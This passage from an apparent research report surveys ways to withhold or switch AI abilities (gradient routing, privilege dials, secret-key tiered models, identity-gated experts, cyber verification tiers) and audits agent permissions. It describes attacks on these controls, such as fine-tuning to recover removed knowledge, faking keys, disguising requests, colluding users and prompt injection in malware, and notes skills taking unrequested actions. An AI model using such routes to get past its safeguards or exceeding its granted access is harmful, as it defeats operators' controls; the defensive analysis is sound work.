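Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more training data for larger models. GRAM, adapters and filtering all gave similar results. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on the subjects that had been removed, and fine-tuning recovered less of the lost performance.

Both trends are less encouraging than they look. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A supplier concerned about whether a model can help with a pathogen needs the absolute figure. The fine-tuning attack also used 0.5 million tokens at every size, which was a shrinking share of the baseline's training data as the models grew.

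The largest model retained virology better than the trend predicted, probably by accident. In the smaller models, a shortcut in the training code had weakened the modules' updates, and the team had compensated by showing GRAM specialised text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they removed the shortcut but kept the extra text. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so chance could account for some of the differences at those sizes.

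### Sixteen profiles from four modules

Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, so GRAM offers 16 profiles. Filtering would need a separate training run for each one. With ten modules, GRAM would offer 1,024 profiles.

The calculation assumes that modules don't interfere with each other. The main comparison covered only the five profiles with at most one module on, and a further test turned on all four. GRAM predicted virology papers equally well with the virology module alone and with all four on, although training had never used that combination. Adapters got worse on every subject when all four were on. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain the difference, and the profiles with two or three modules on haven't been tested this way. As they increased the number of modules to 20 in the story experiment, the score on kept topics stayed at about 0.9 and the score on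 removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

A supplier can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. Ability in the module's subject rose steadily with that number, while performance on general text didn't change. A supplier could use this to raise a new customer's access in stages, though it is unclear who else would need partial ability in a subject like virology.

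### Gradient routing when labels are missing

All these results assume that every document has a correct subject label. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters, GRAM did better than filtering. It scored 0.60 on removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. It did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99).

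A filter can remove only the virology papers it detects, so the model still learns from the unlabelled ones. GRAM trains the core and all the modules together on unlabelled text. The virology module has already started to specialise by this point, and most of what the model learns from an unlabelled virology paper seems to end up there. Researchers call this absorption, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested the explanation directly.

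The missing labels in this experiment were random, which is an easier case than those found in practice. A real classifier tends to miss the same sorts of document, such as virology in an unusual language or format, and the module might not absorb a type of text that was never labelled in the training data.

Cloud and colleagues had found the same advantage when they introduced gradient routing in 2024. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method and tested it with a real classifier. In their version, selective gradient masking, the developer reserves a few neurons and attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to each other) for the unwanted subject. Text that the classifier confidently assigns to the subject changes only the reserved weights. Text that clearly belongs elsewhere trains the model with the reserved weights turned off, and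 uncertain text trains all the weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero, which gives the model a fixed profile.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The table shows how much biology text the model needed to return to the baseline's level.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
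|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Selective gradient masking also gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either filter did. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. In separate tests on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unlabelled material leaked into the general weights of the larger models.

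*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) applies the idea to isolate many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The model has two removable adapters, one that the developer plans to keep and one that the developer plans to remove. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, the training program does not update the first and doubles the update to the second. This could be useful for harmful propensities, which data filtering seems poorly suited to removing.

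### What GRAM has yet to show

Like filtering, GRAM may be unable to remove a subject such as virology without weakening closely related ones that the developer wants to keep. Roland and colleagues also tested the models straight after pre-training, before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests, and they don't know whether that later training would strengthen or weaken the separation. If a developer fine-tuned the whole model on conversations that included virology, the core might learn the subject. The Lisp and virology results measure only prediction error, which usually tracks performance on real tasks but doesn't establish that a model with virology off would fail to help with a laboratory protocol. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in its production models.

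### Least-privilege language models

GRAM has to be part of the original training run, so a method that works on a finished model would be much easier to adopt. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose one based on least privilege. They define a model's privilege on a request as the set of internal computations it can perform. Lowering the privilege makes some of these computations impossible, whereas refusal training leaves them all available.

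Much of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying its activations by large tables of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace such a table W with the product of two smaller ones, B and A. The product is a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, each made from one column of B and one row of A. A privilege setting g uses only the first g pieces:

W(g) = B_g A_g = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

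Here B_i is column i of B and A_i is row i of A. At g = 2 the model uses two pieces, and at g = 3 it uses the same two and one more, so raising g only adds possible computations. Dropping pieces from an ordinary model makes it break down, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune the new tables. Each training step uses the full setting and one lower setting chosen at random.

They divide the control system into three parts:

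1. The monitor collects signals about a request, such as its text, the user's role or how uncertain the model is.
2. The allocator uses those signals to choose g.
3. The enforcer runs the model with W(g) in place of W.

When a one-billion-parameter model checked whether brackets balanced, lowering g hurt its performance on hard problems first. One allocator started each problem at a low setting and raised it if the model was uncertain. It reached accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95% with lower average privilege than a fixed setting, though it sometimes had to run the model several times.

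A single setting for the whole model can't remove its ability in chemistry without also weakening it in subjects like history. Rauba and colleagues therefore lowered g only in selected blocks of a half-billion-parameter model, which they had fine-tuned on about a billion tokens. Lowering g in some combinations of blocks reduced the model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little or no loss in other subjects. They warn that clever prompts or further fine-tuning might bring the abilities back.

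GRAM's developers know what the virology module contains because they decided what to train it on. Rauba and colleagues instead search a finished model for blocks it relies on to answer chemistry questions. A search that tries enough combinations will find some that lower the score on those questions only by luck. Testing the chosen combination on new questions would show whether that has happened.

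### How much suppression survived on new questions

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) applied the same technique to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and gave it 84 separate dials with ten levels each, or 10⁸⁴ possible settings. They split every set of test questions in two, searched for good settings using one half, and looked at the other half only once, after the search.

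The table shows how many percentage points each profile took off the model's score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The last column shows how far above guessing the unrestricted model scored on the new questions.

| Subject to suppress | Drop on questions used in the search | Drop on new questions | Unrestricted score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
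| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 |

On new questions, about half of the biology suppression and two-thirds of the chemistry suppression disappeared. The cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at cybersecurity. With the biology profile, the model kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing, so the profile is of no practical use as a safeguard.

The profiles weren't very selective either. On new questions, the biology profile lowered the chemistry score by 4.5 points, more than it lowered the biology score. The cybersecurity profile lowered biology by 3.8 points and chemistry by 4.9. When Vanagas and colleagues repeated the experiments on another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the chemistry profile raised the chemistry score on new questions by about 4 points.

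They had limited the search to settings that kept the model fluent, allowing its perplexity on ordinary text to rise by no more than 10%. Looser limits would allow more suppression but do more damage to the model's other abilities. They also checked whether the suppressed knowledge was gone or only hidden, by training a linear probe to read answers from the model's last layer. On new questions, the probe lost accuracy about as fast as the model did. This suggests that the little knowledge these profiles suppressed was removed rather than hidden, at least as far as a simple probe can detect.

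### Combining restrictions

Vanagas and colleagues also worked out what happens when restrictions combine, and their analysis applies to any model with adjustable parts, including GRAM. Suppose, with made-up levels, that a model has three dials that go up to 10.

| Profile | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biology | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| No chemistry | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Both restrictions on one user | 3 | 4 | 10 |
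| Upper limit for two users working together | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A user subject to both restrictions gets the lower level on every dial, which mathematicians call the meet of the two profiles. Taking the higher level on every dial gives their join. A set of profiles in which every pair has a meet and a join is a lattice.

Adding a restriction can weaken an existing one, because turning down a dial sometimes makes the model better at a subject. When Vanagas and colleagues turned down a single dial, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. A user with a biology restriction and a second restriction could therefore be better at biology than a user with the biology restriction alone. In practice, adding restrictions made the suppression slightly stronger on average. No combined profile lost more than 2.4 points of suppression on new questions, and none of those losses was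 statistically significant.

Usefulness has no such guarantee. Vanagas and colleagues prove by example that no formula can bound the damage from a combination of restrictions based on the damage from each one. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly as long as its score for the right option is ahead of the others. Suppose it leads by 1.0 on every question in some harmless subject, and each restriction reduces the lead by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a lead of 0.4, so every answer is still right, but both together reduce it to −0.2, which makes every answer wrong. A supplier who tested each restriction separately would have found no damage.

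This also happened in practice on SmolLM2. Each of the three profiles alone changed the score in unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by at most 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. A supplier with many restrictions would therefore have to test every combination it plans to offer. GRAM's modules may combine better because training prepared the core to work with and without them, but a supplier with 16 or 1,024 profiles would still have to test each one it plans to offer.

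### Users who share their answers

Two users with different profiles can pass questions to each other and keep the better answer. Vanagas and colleagues show that such a group does at least as well on each subject as its best member in that subject. They conclude that a supplier should test security at the join of the members' profiles, because safety at each profile doesn't guarantee safety at the join.

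Their requirement covers only subjects that every member of the group lacks. If the laboratory's account has virology enabled and another employee's doesn't, the laboratory can forward the answer to that employee, and no setting inside the model will prevent it. The payroll example has the same gap between permission and authority.

Testing the join may be stricter than necessary, because colluding users can only collect answers from the models they have, not run a model with the higher level on every dial. In the Qwen experiment, three of the four joins set every dial back to full because the separate profiles had turned down different dials. Two users who both lacked biology could therefore fail this test even if neither could get a good biology answer.

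The calculation is simpler with GRAM because each module belongs to a subject. If virology is off for both users, it is also off in the join. The users could still combine answers from permitted subjects, such as nuclear physics for one and cybersecurity for the other, to make a plan that neither could have made alone. The tests of single subjects don't measure this.

### Adapters and secret keys

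Earlier systems for switching abilities put the sensitive part in a separate file or behind a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) surveys several of them. AdapterSwap keeps each subject in its own adapter and limits which adapters a user's request can draw on. FlexOlmo combines independently trained modules that an operator can include or leave out. Locket instead uses adapters that make the model refuse to use locked features, so the abilities themselves remain.

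SudoLM trains a model to reveal certain knowledge only if the prompt contains a secret key. El Feghali and colleagues object that an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model to behave as if the key were present, as researchers have done with password-locked models. Adapters avoid that weakness if the developer keeps them private, but then the developer has to distribute a large file securely to every authorised user.

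El Feghali and colleagues propose a tiered language model that anyone can download as a single file and run. A user with the key, a list of position swaps, can rearrange certain attention heads and neurons, which make up about 5% of the parameters. This turns the same weights into a second model with extra abilities.

The developer trains both arrangements together on public text, then fine-tunes the swappable weights on private data in the secret arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public model's behaviour. Running the secret arrangement on every twentieth step is enough, which adds about 5% to the training compute. For the 650-million-parameter model, the key takes up about 13 kilobytes, compared with 11 megabytes for an adapter of similar performance.

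In the secret arrangement, the models learned Spanish, learned to follow instructions and memorised 400 invented biographies. The public arrangement gained none of this. El Feghali and colleagues then tried to extract the biographies without the full key:

- They fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies and asked about the rest. It got none right, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any biographies did equally badly.
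- They applied random parts of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of it.
- They looked for unusual weights. They could partly identify which ones the key moves, but not where each one goes.

These results are encouraging for defending against an attacker who has the model's weights, a threat that the other switchable designs mostly don't address. But the models are tiny, the secrets are harmless, and nobody has proved that finding the key is hard. El Feghali and colleagues also didn't try a systematic search for the swaps, which an attacker could run.

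Even a perfect key would work poorly as a per-task grant, because the developer can't revoke it when the task ends. If one user leaks the key, everyone who downloaded the file permanently gains the restricted abilities.

| Design | What switches the ability | Against somebody who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | The supplier turns modules on or off | Works only if the supplier leaves the module out of the file; the rest then resists modest fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model |
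| Lower-privilege settings, as in Rauba and colleagues and Vanagas and colleagues | The supplier turns dials down | No protection, because the holder can turn them up |
| Adapters | The supplier attaches or withholds a file | Works only if the supplier keeps the file private |
| SudoLM | A key in the prompt | Fine-tuning can imitate the key |
| Tiered language models | A secret rearrangement of the weights | Resisted three kinds of attack on very small models |

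### Who decides the setting

Most of these papers focus on how to switch abilities and include little on how to decide when to switch them. Rauba and colleagues leave room for an allocator that reads the user's prompt and could therefore set privileges for each task. But it would share the weakness of Noyan's permission classifier, because a customer could unlock virology abilities by describing a pathogen experiment as vaccine homework.

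Their uncertainty-based allocator is also weak as a safeguard because it raises the privilege when a question is hard for the restricted model. Questions about a subject the model has lost will be hard for it, so the allocator would tend to restore the abilities the supplier wanted to withhold. It makes sense for saving computation on easy problems, but not for preventing unknown users from getting help with virology.

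Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small program called a router picks a few of them for each token. They add private experts to two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and train only those. A record from the supplier's identity system, rather than the prompt, determines which experts the router can choose from. If the record denies access, the software sets the private experts' scores to minus infinity before the router chooses. A missing or badly formed record counts as a denial.

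The tests covered 64 attack scenarios, including prompts that claimed special roles, damaged records and batches that mixed users with different rights. These produced 96 cases in which the system should have denied access, and no private expert ran in any of them. Sensors attached to the experts confirmed the logs. An adapter of about the same size with an on/off gate did less well, running 1,225 times when it should have been off, or about 0.04% as often as when it was on. A gate that works in principle can evidently fail because of ordinary software faults, so suppliers should measure which parts run and not rely on the model's answers.

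This shows that the private experts were off, but not that the ability was absent. The experts were for using software tools. On one test, the model used tools correctly in 72.0% of cases with the private experts, compared with 50.7% for the original public model. On another test, the private experts made almost no difference. Huang and Singh do not claim to have removed knowledge, because the public part of the model may already have it. Their work therefore complements GRAM, which is designed to keep the knowledge out of the public part but has no tested system for deciding who gets access to it.

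Users can't change a trusted record through persuasion, but the record can still be wrong, for example if someone steals the laboratory's password or a member of the laboratory misuses legitimate access. An account-level record also identifies the user but not the task, so the laboratory's account would have virology enabled even when somebody uses it to summarise report.txt. A supplier could combine the two approaches by using the record to set a maximum and an allocator to choose a lower setting for each task, much as a file grant is capped at the employee's role.

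If the module is switched on by mistake, the user can draw on everything in it for that request. As with an expired file permission, switching the module off doesn't remove the answer from the conversation, so a model with virology off can still use it. Huang and Singh prevent requests with different rights from sharing the model's stored intermediate results, but they leave tools, document search and later actions to separate controls. A supplier that switches abilities between tasks would therefore have to start a new conversation each time.

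## What frontier model releases show about withheld abilities and verified access

While GRAM is still at the research stage, suppliers of the most capable models have limited dangerous abilities in cruder ways, mainly in cybersecurity. Some avoid training a model to hack. Others leave the ability in the model, block most requests that would use it, and relax the blocks for vetted customers.

Model releases are weaker evidence than the experiments in earlier sections. A company changes many things between one model and the next, usually publishes a single version, and runs most of the tests itself. A release can therefore show that something happened, but it seldom shows why.

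### Claude models without cyber training

Someone attacking software usually finds a vulnerability (a flaw that could let an outsider in) and then writes an exploit (code that uses the flaw to get in).

Anthropic tried to reduce these abilities selectively while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026. It evidently didn't rely on the result, because it also put filters on the model's security work. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists Opus 4.7 among the models whose filters the company has relaxed for vetted customers.

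Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on any cyber tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the newer model still became much better at them because its general abilities had improved. OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws with little human guidance. On this test, Opus 5 found flaws about as successfully as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model for security work, but was far worse at exploiting them.

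The ability to find flaws probably came back because it is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Anthropic also describes Opus 5 tracing a real bug in a popular package manager to its cause and fixing a case that the community's patch had missed. A model that can do this for a programmer can do much the same for an attacker. Developing exploits may depend more on specialised practice, such as getting past a system's built-in protections, which a model would seldom get from everyday coding.

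That explanation is plausible but untested. Mythos 5 might just be better at programming, although other results make this unlikely. Claude Fable 5 is the generally available version of Mythos 5, and Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on one coding test and beat it on another, Frontier-Bench. However, Opus 4.8 answered the Frontier-Bench requests that Fable 5's filters stopped, which may have lowered Fable 5's score. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to train a second copy of Opus 5 with cyber tasks included.

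Avoiding cyber tasks is also a milder step than filtering the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5 was trained partly on a general crawl of the public web, which presumably contained plenty of writing about security. The release therefore can't show how a model would perform if its training data contained nothing about security.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

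The Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download its models' weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) summarises how the company then tried to limit the model's hacking ability.

Moonshot noticed that the ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising as post-training grew. It traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

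Unlike Anthropic, Moonshot reported a comparison with a version trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The table also includes two figures for other models, taken from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

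| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |

With the security data, the score rose 57.2 points above Kimi K3's. Without it, the score still rose 47.7 points, about five-sixths as much. But removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, a larger effect than the drop in the score suggests.

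Even so, an attacker could probably make up the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model with success rate p per attempt would solve a task within n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two scores would then correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. At 43%, five attempts would solve about 94% of tasks, more than the unrestricted version solved in three attempts. This is only a rough guide because real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them.

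Someone with the weights can also retrain the model on security material. The filtering experiments described earlier give little reason to expect this to be expensive, particularly for a model that already solves 81% of the tasks.

According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was to keep an open model from extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is narrower than making the model safe. Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The scores fit the stated aim, since the released model scores below DeepSeek's on this test, whereas the version with security data would have scored above it.

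But a policy of staying behind the leading models permits more hacking ability with every generation, and the limit is rising quickly. NIST, the US standards institute, found Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, which was the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. A few months later, K3's successor solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test, even after the removal.

Opus 5 remained weak at writing exploits without cyber training, while Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote them for four-fifths of its test cases after Moonshot had removed the security data. The tests differ too much to compare these results directly. Moonshot's test supplied hints about flaws that others had already found, while OSS-Fuzz required Opus 5 to find the flaws first. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also built on a model that could already exploit a third of the flaws. In both cases, general coding skill restored much of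 what the developer had left out.

### One model behind two sets of filters

A supplier can sell the same model under different access rules instead of leaving an ability out. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it introduced in June 2026. They are one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strict filters and is generally available, while Mythos 5 has looser filters and is for vetted users. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes their successors the same way.

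The filters are classifiers, and when one flags a request, Anthropic can send it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Opus 5 works the same way. In Anthropic's own apps, its flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 by default. Customers who connect their own software can choose to use this fallback or block the requests.

The fallback changes the capability profile for a single request, as GRAM would by switching off a module. But the fallback replaces the whole model, so a programmer whose harmless question triggers the filter gets a weaker answer in every respect.

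Sending blocked requests to a second model withholds an ability only if that model lacks it. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Yet Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological skills, and slightly better on some. Anthropic cites other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger in this field. It also considers long, independent research projects the main danger, and Opus 5 handles those less well. For a short question, though, the fallback may withhold very little, and the protection then depends on Opus 5's own filters.

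Lighter filters can be acceptable when a model's ability is partly limited. At release, Opus 5 let every user search source code for flaws but blocked penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its defences), exploit writing and searches of compiled programs. Attackers more often work from compiled programs because they lack the source code. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The *System Card* describes permission to search source code as the only change from Fable 5's cyber safeguards, so such searches probably accounted for most of Fable 5's interventions. Many of the users Fable 5 blocked may have been checking their own code.

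### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic's first and most restrictive arrangement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), was announced in April and gave selected organisations access to Mythos to secure important software. The project helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Meanwhile, the Cyber Verification Program offered vetted users of Opus and Sonnet a single level of relaxed filtering.

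Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single access level with three tiers in October, and Glasswing members move to the highest tier. All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and differ only in their cyber filters. The filters for biology and other subjects stay in place.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
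| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

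Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a catalogued flaw. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. The applicant must list activities that the Red Team tier doesn't allow, which is a form of least privilege applied to a whole team.

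After approval, an administrator turns on the access. In the Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, they assign it to a workspace and add the people who need it. On Enterprise plans, they assign it to a role. Administrators count towards the Console's user limit, and if an organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it complies.

Anthropic also restricts API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. In the Console, Defense Access workspaces may use only keys that expire within seven days, and workspaces in the two higher tiers must turn keys off. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting keys too. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a short-lived credential. The change matters because a stolen seven-day key could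 work for days, far longer than AWS recommends for agents' credentials.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. To make that possible, it normally requires participants to let it retain their data. Withdrawing access stops further use of the models, but Anthropic can't recall an exploit that a participant has already saved.

The programme also limits what vetted users may pass on. A tier covers an organisation's own security work, and work for clients requires separate approval. An approved managed service may give clients finished results that its staff have reviewed, but clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model under relaxed filters. These rules address the gap between permission and authority, since without them a client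 that had failed the checks could get the same help through a firm that had passed.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It also offers vetted users separate models fine-tuned to permit more security work. Fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals, which loosening an outside classifier doesn't affect. But the supplier then has another model to test, run and protect from theft.

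### Access for organisations instead of tasks

Anthropic's programme grants access to organisations, which assign it to workspaces or roles without needing a separate grant for each task. In-house and government teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance, but the access stays on between tests. In the running example, an IT specialist with a Defense Access role would still have relaxed filters while asking the model to summarise report.txt.

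The classifiers judge individual requests, so even a vetted user can be refused. Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. A classifier decides whether a request belongs to a permitted category of work, but it can't establish that the request is part of an authorised job.

There is a good case for vetting organisations. Anthropic points out that the abilities needed to find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. The same request to break into a server can be legitimate from the server's owner and criminal from anyone else. A task description is also easy to invent, as Noyan's classifier illustrates, while a year-old company with certified staff and published work is harder to fake. And a team responding to a break-in can't wait two days for someone to review each step.

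These arguments are reasons to check the organisation first, but not to leave access on between jobs. A customer can already get closer to per-task grants by creating a workspace for one penetration test, adding only the testers, and turning access off afterwards. This wouldn't restrict the model to the right target, so the customer could also use the outbound network controls that Red Team Access requires, allowing connections only to the systems under test.

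Suppliers could make such arrangements easier. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it began letting developers change the model's tools partway through a conversation without losing the prompt cache, the stored results of processing the earlier text. This makes it cheaper to give an agent a tool for one step and then remove it. A similar control for cyber access would let a vetted company turn that access on only for an approved test.

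### Blocked work and smaller defenders

The most immediate drawback is that these restrictions hinder legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on its general models block most cyber work, and that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks on tasks their tier allows. People who urgently need Red Team Access may wait more than two weeks, though Anthropic gives qualified applicants a lower tier in the meantime.

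Verification favours large organisations. Independent testers, however skilled, can apply only for Defense Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certifications, and evidence of recent work.

Small companies also get less precise control. Enterprise customers can limit Defense Access to a role, but on Team plans it applies to every user, so a ten-person company can't give it to its one security specialist without giving it to the other nine people. The organisations least able to pay for security staff therefore have the most unneeded access.

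Small defenders can still apply for Defense Access, including individual researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in model credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Anthropic later added free scans for open-source projects. A volunteer can benefit from a scan without an identity check or direct access to Mythos, but still has to deal with what it finds. Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing's discoveries have not yet reduced cyber risk enough and that many defenders are severely short of resources.

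Vetted users give up some privacy to gain access. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for models without their usual filters. This may be hard to accept for a firm whose work uncovers clients' unpatched flaws, because the retained data could be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic allows some organisations an exemption for internal use and is developing a way for eligible customers to store the data in systems they control.

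### Dependence on filters and identity checks

Leaving an ability out of a model, even incompletely, limits what someone can do after getting past its filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so anyone who gets past Fable 5's cyber filters reaches the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Opus 5 is much worse at writing exploits, even without its filters.

While Mythos was still restricted to selected organisations, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that wider release would need highly robust safeguards. Anthropic had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had, because it is hard to make a filter both strong and precise. Fable 5's filters deal with this partly by blocking much legitimate work. The 85% reduction for Opus 5 indicates how much a supplier can relax the filters when it worries less about the ability they restrict.

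Identity checks can also fail if a criminal steals a vetted employee's account or the employee misuses it. User limits, strong login requirements and monitoring reduce the damage, but a 75-person team still has 75 accounts to attack. The checks also depend on which service the customer uses to reach the model. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, so Anthropic limits the programme there to organisations exempt from data retention.

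Checking a user's identity doesn't verify the text the model reads. Defense Access covers malware analysis, in which an agent works through code written by criminals. If that code contains a prompt injection, the agent may follow it under the analyst's account and with the analyst's relaxed filters. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the agent misuses an ability instead of a file permission. The analyst's employer can limit the damage by running the agent on a machine with no credentials and no route to other systems.

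## What records of deployed agents show about standing permissions

Companies seldom publish the permissions they give their agents, so most of the evidence comes from public code, one supplier's usage figures and incident reports. Audits of the public code cover skills and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that give agents tools. They show what a tool requests or can do, but not what the company installing it allows.

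### Audits of skills and tool servers

SkillScope provides the most direct measurement, finding excessive actions in about 10% of 68,312 public skills. Wu and colleagues first flagged 8,328 skills as suspicious, then confirmed about four-fifths of them. Of the confirmed skills, 55% did something the task hadn't called for, and the other 45% collected more data than the task needed. The true rate could be higher, because SkillScope can't confirm excessive actions it didn't flag.

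The largest count for MCP servers comes from *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which scanned the code of 2,562 applications without running it. Of these, 1,438 (56%) had functions that use the network and 1,237 (48%) had functions that use system resources. These figures measure what the tools can access, but not how much of that access is unnecessary. A weather tool, for example, has to use the network. Less popular applications often had a disproportionate number of high-risk operations, which is worrying because fewer people have probably checked them.

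To find surplus permissions, an auditor has to compare what a tool requests with what it uses. *MAP* (2026) proposes a test for servers that connect agents to databases. It counts a server as over-provisioned if the setup instructions request a higher class of access than the code needs. For example, an analytics server should only read data, but it may share a database account with services that also change records. If an agent tries to change a record, the database allows it because the credential is valid, much as Tymshare's operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

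Standing permissions also tend to grow. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools, some of which delete files or logs. (Parkinson and colleagues counted about 40, so the number presumably varies by version or settings.) Most programs that run agents gave users no easy way to select a safe subset, and almost all added new tools automatically. If GitHub added a tool for deleting whole projects, agents in those programs would get it without anyone's approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, describes the same problem with credentials, where new features request more access and nobody reduces it when a feature is retired.

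### How people answer approval prompts

An agent with broad permissions can still ask its user before each risky action, which makes a standing permission work something like a grant for one action. All the usage figures here come from Anthropic, which sells the product and wants customers to adopt its automatic alternative.

The 93% acceptance rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a rate of 97%. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful user will approve about 97% of them, so neither rate proves that users are careless.

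Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model decides whether to allow each action. The figures in the table are derived from the published totals.

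| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

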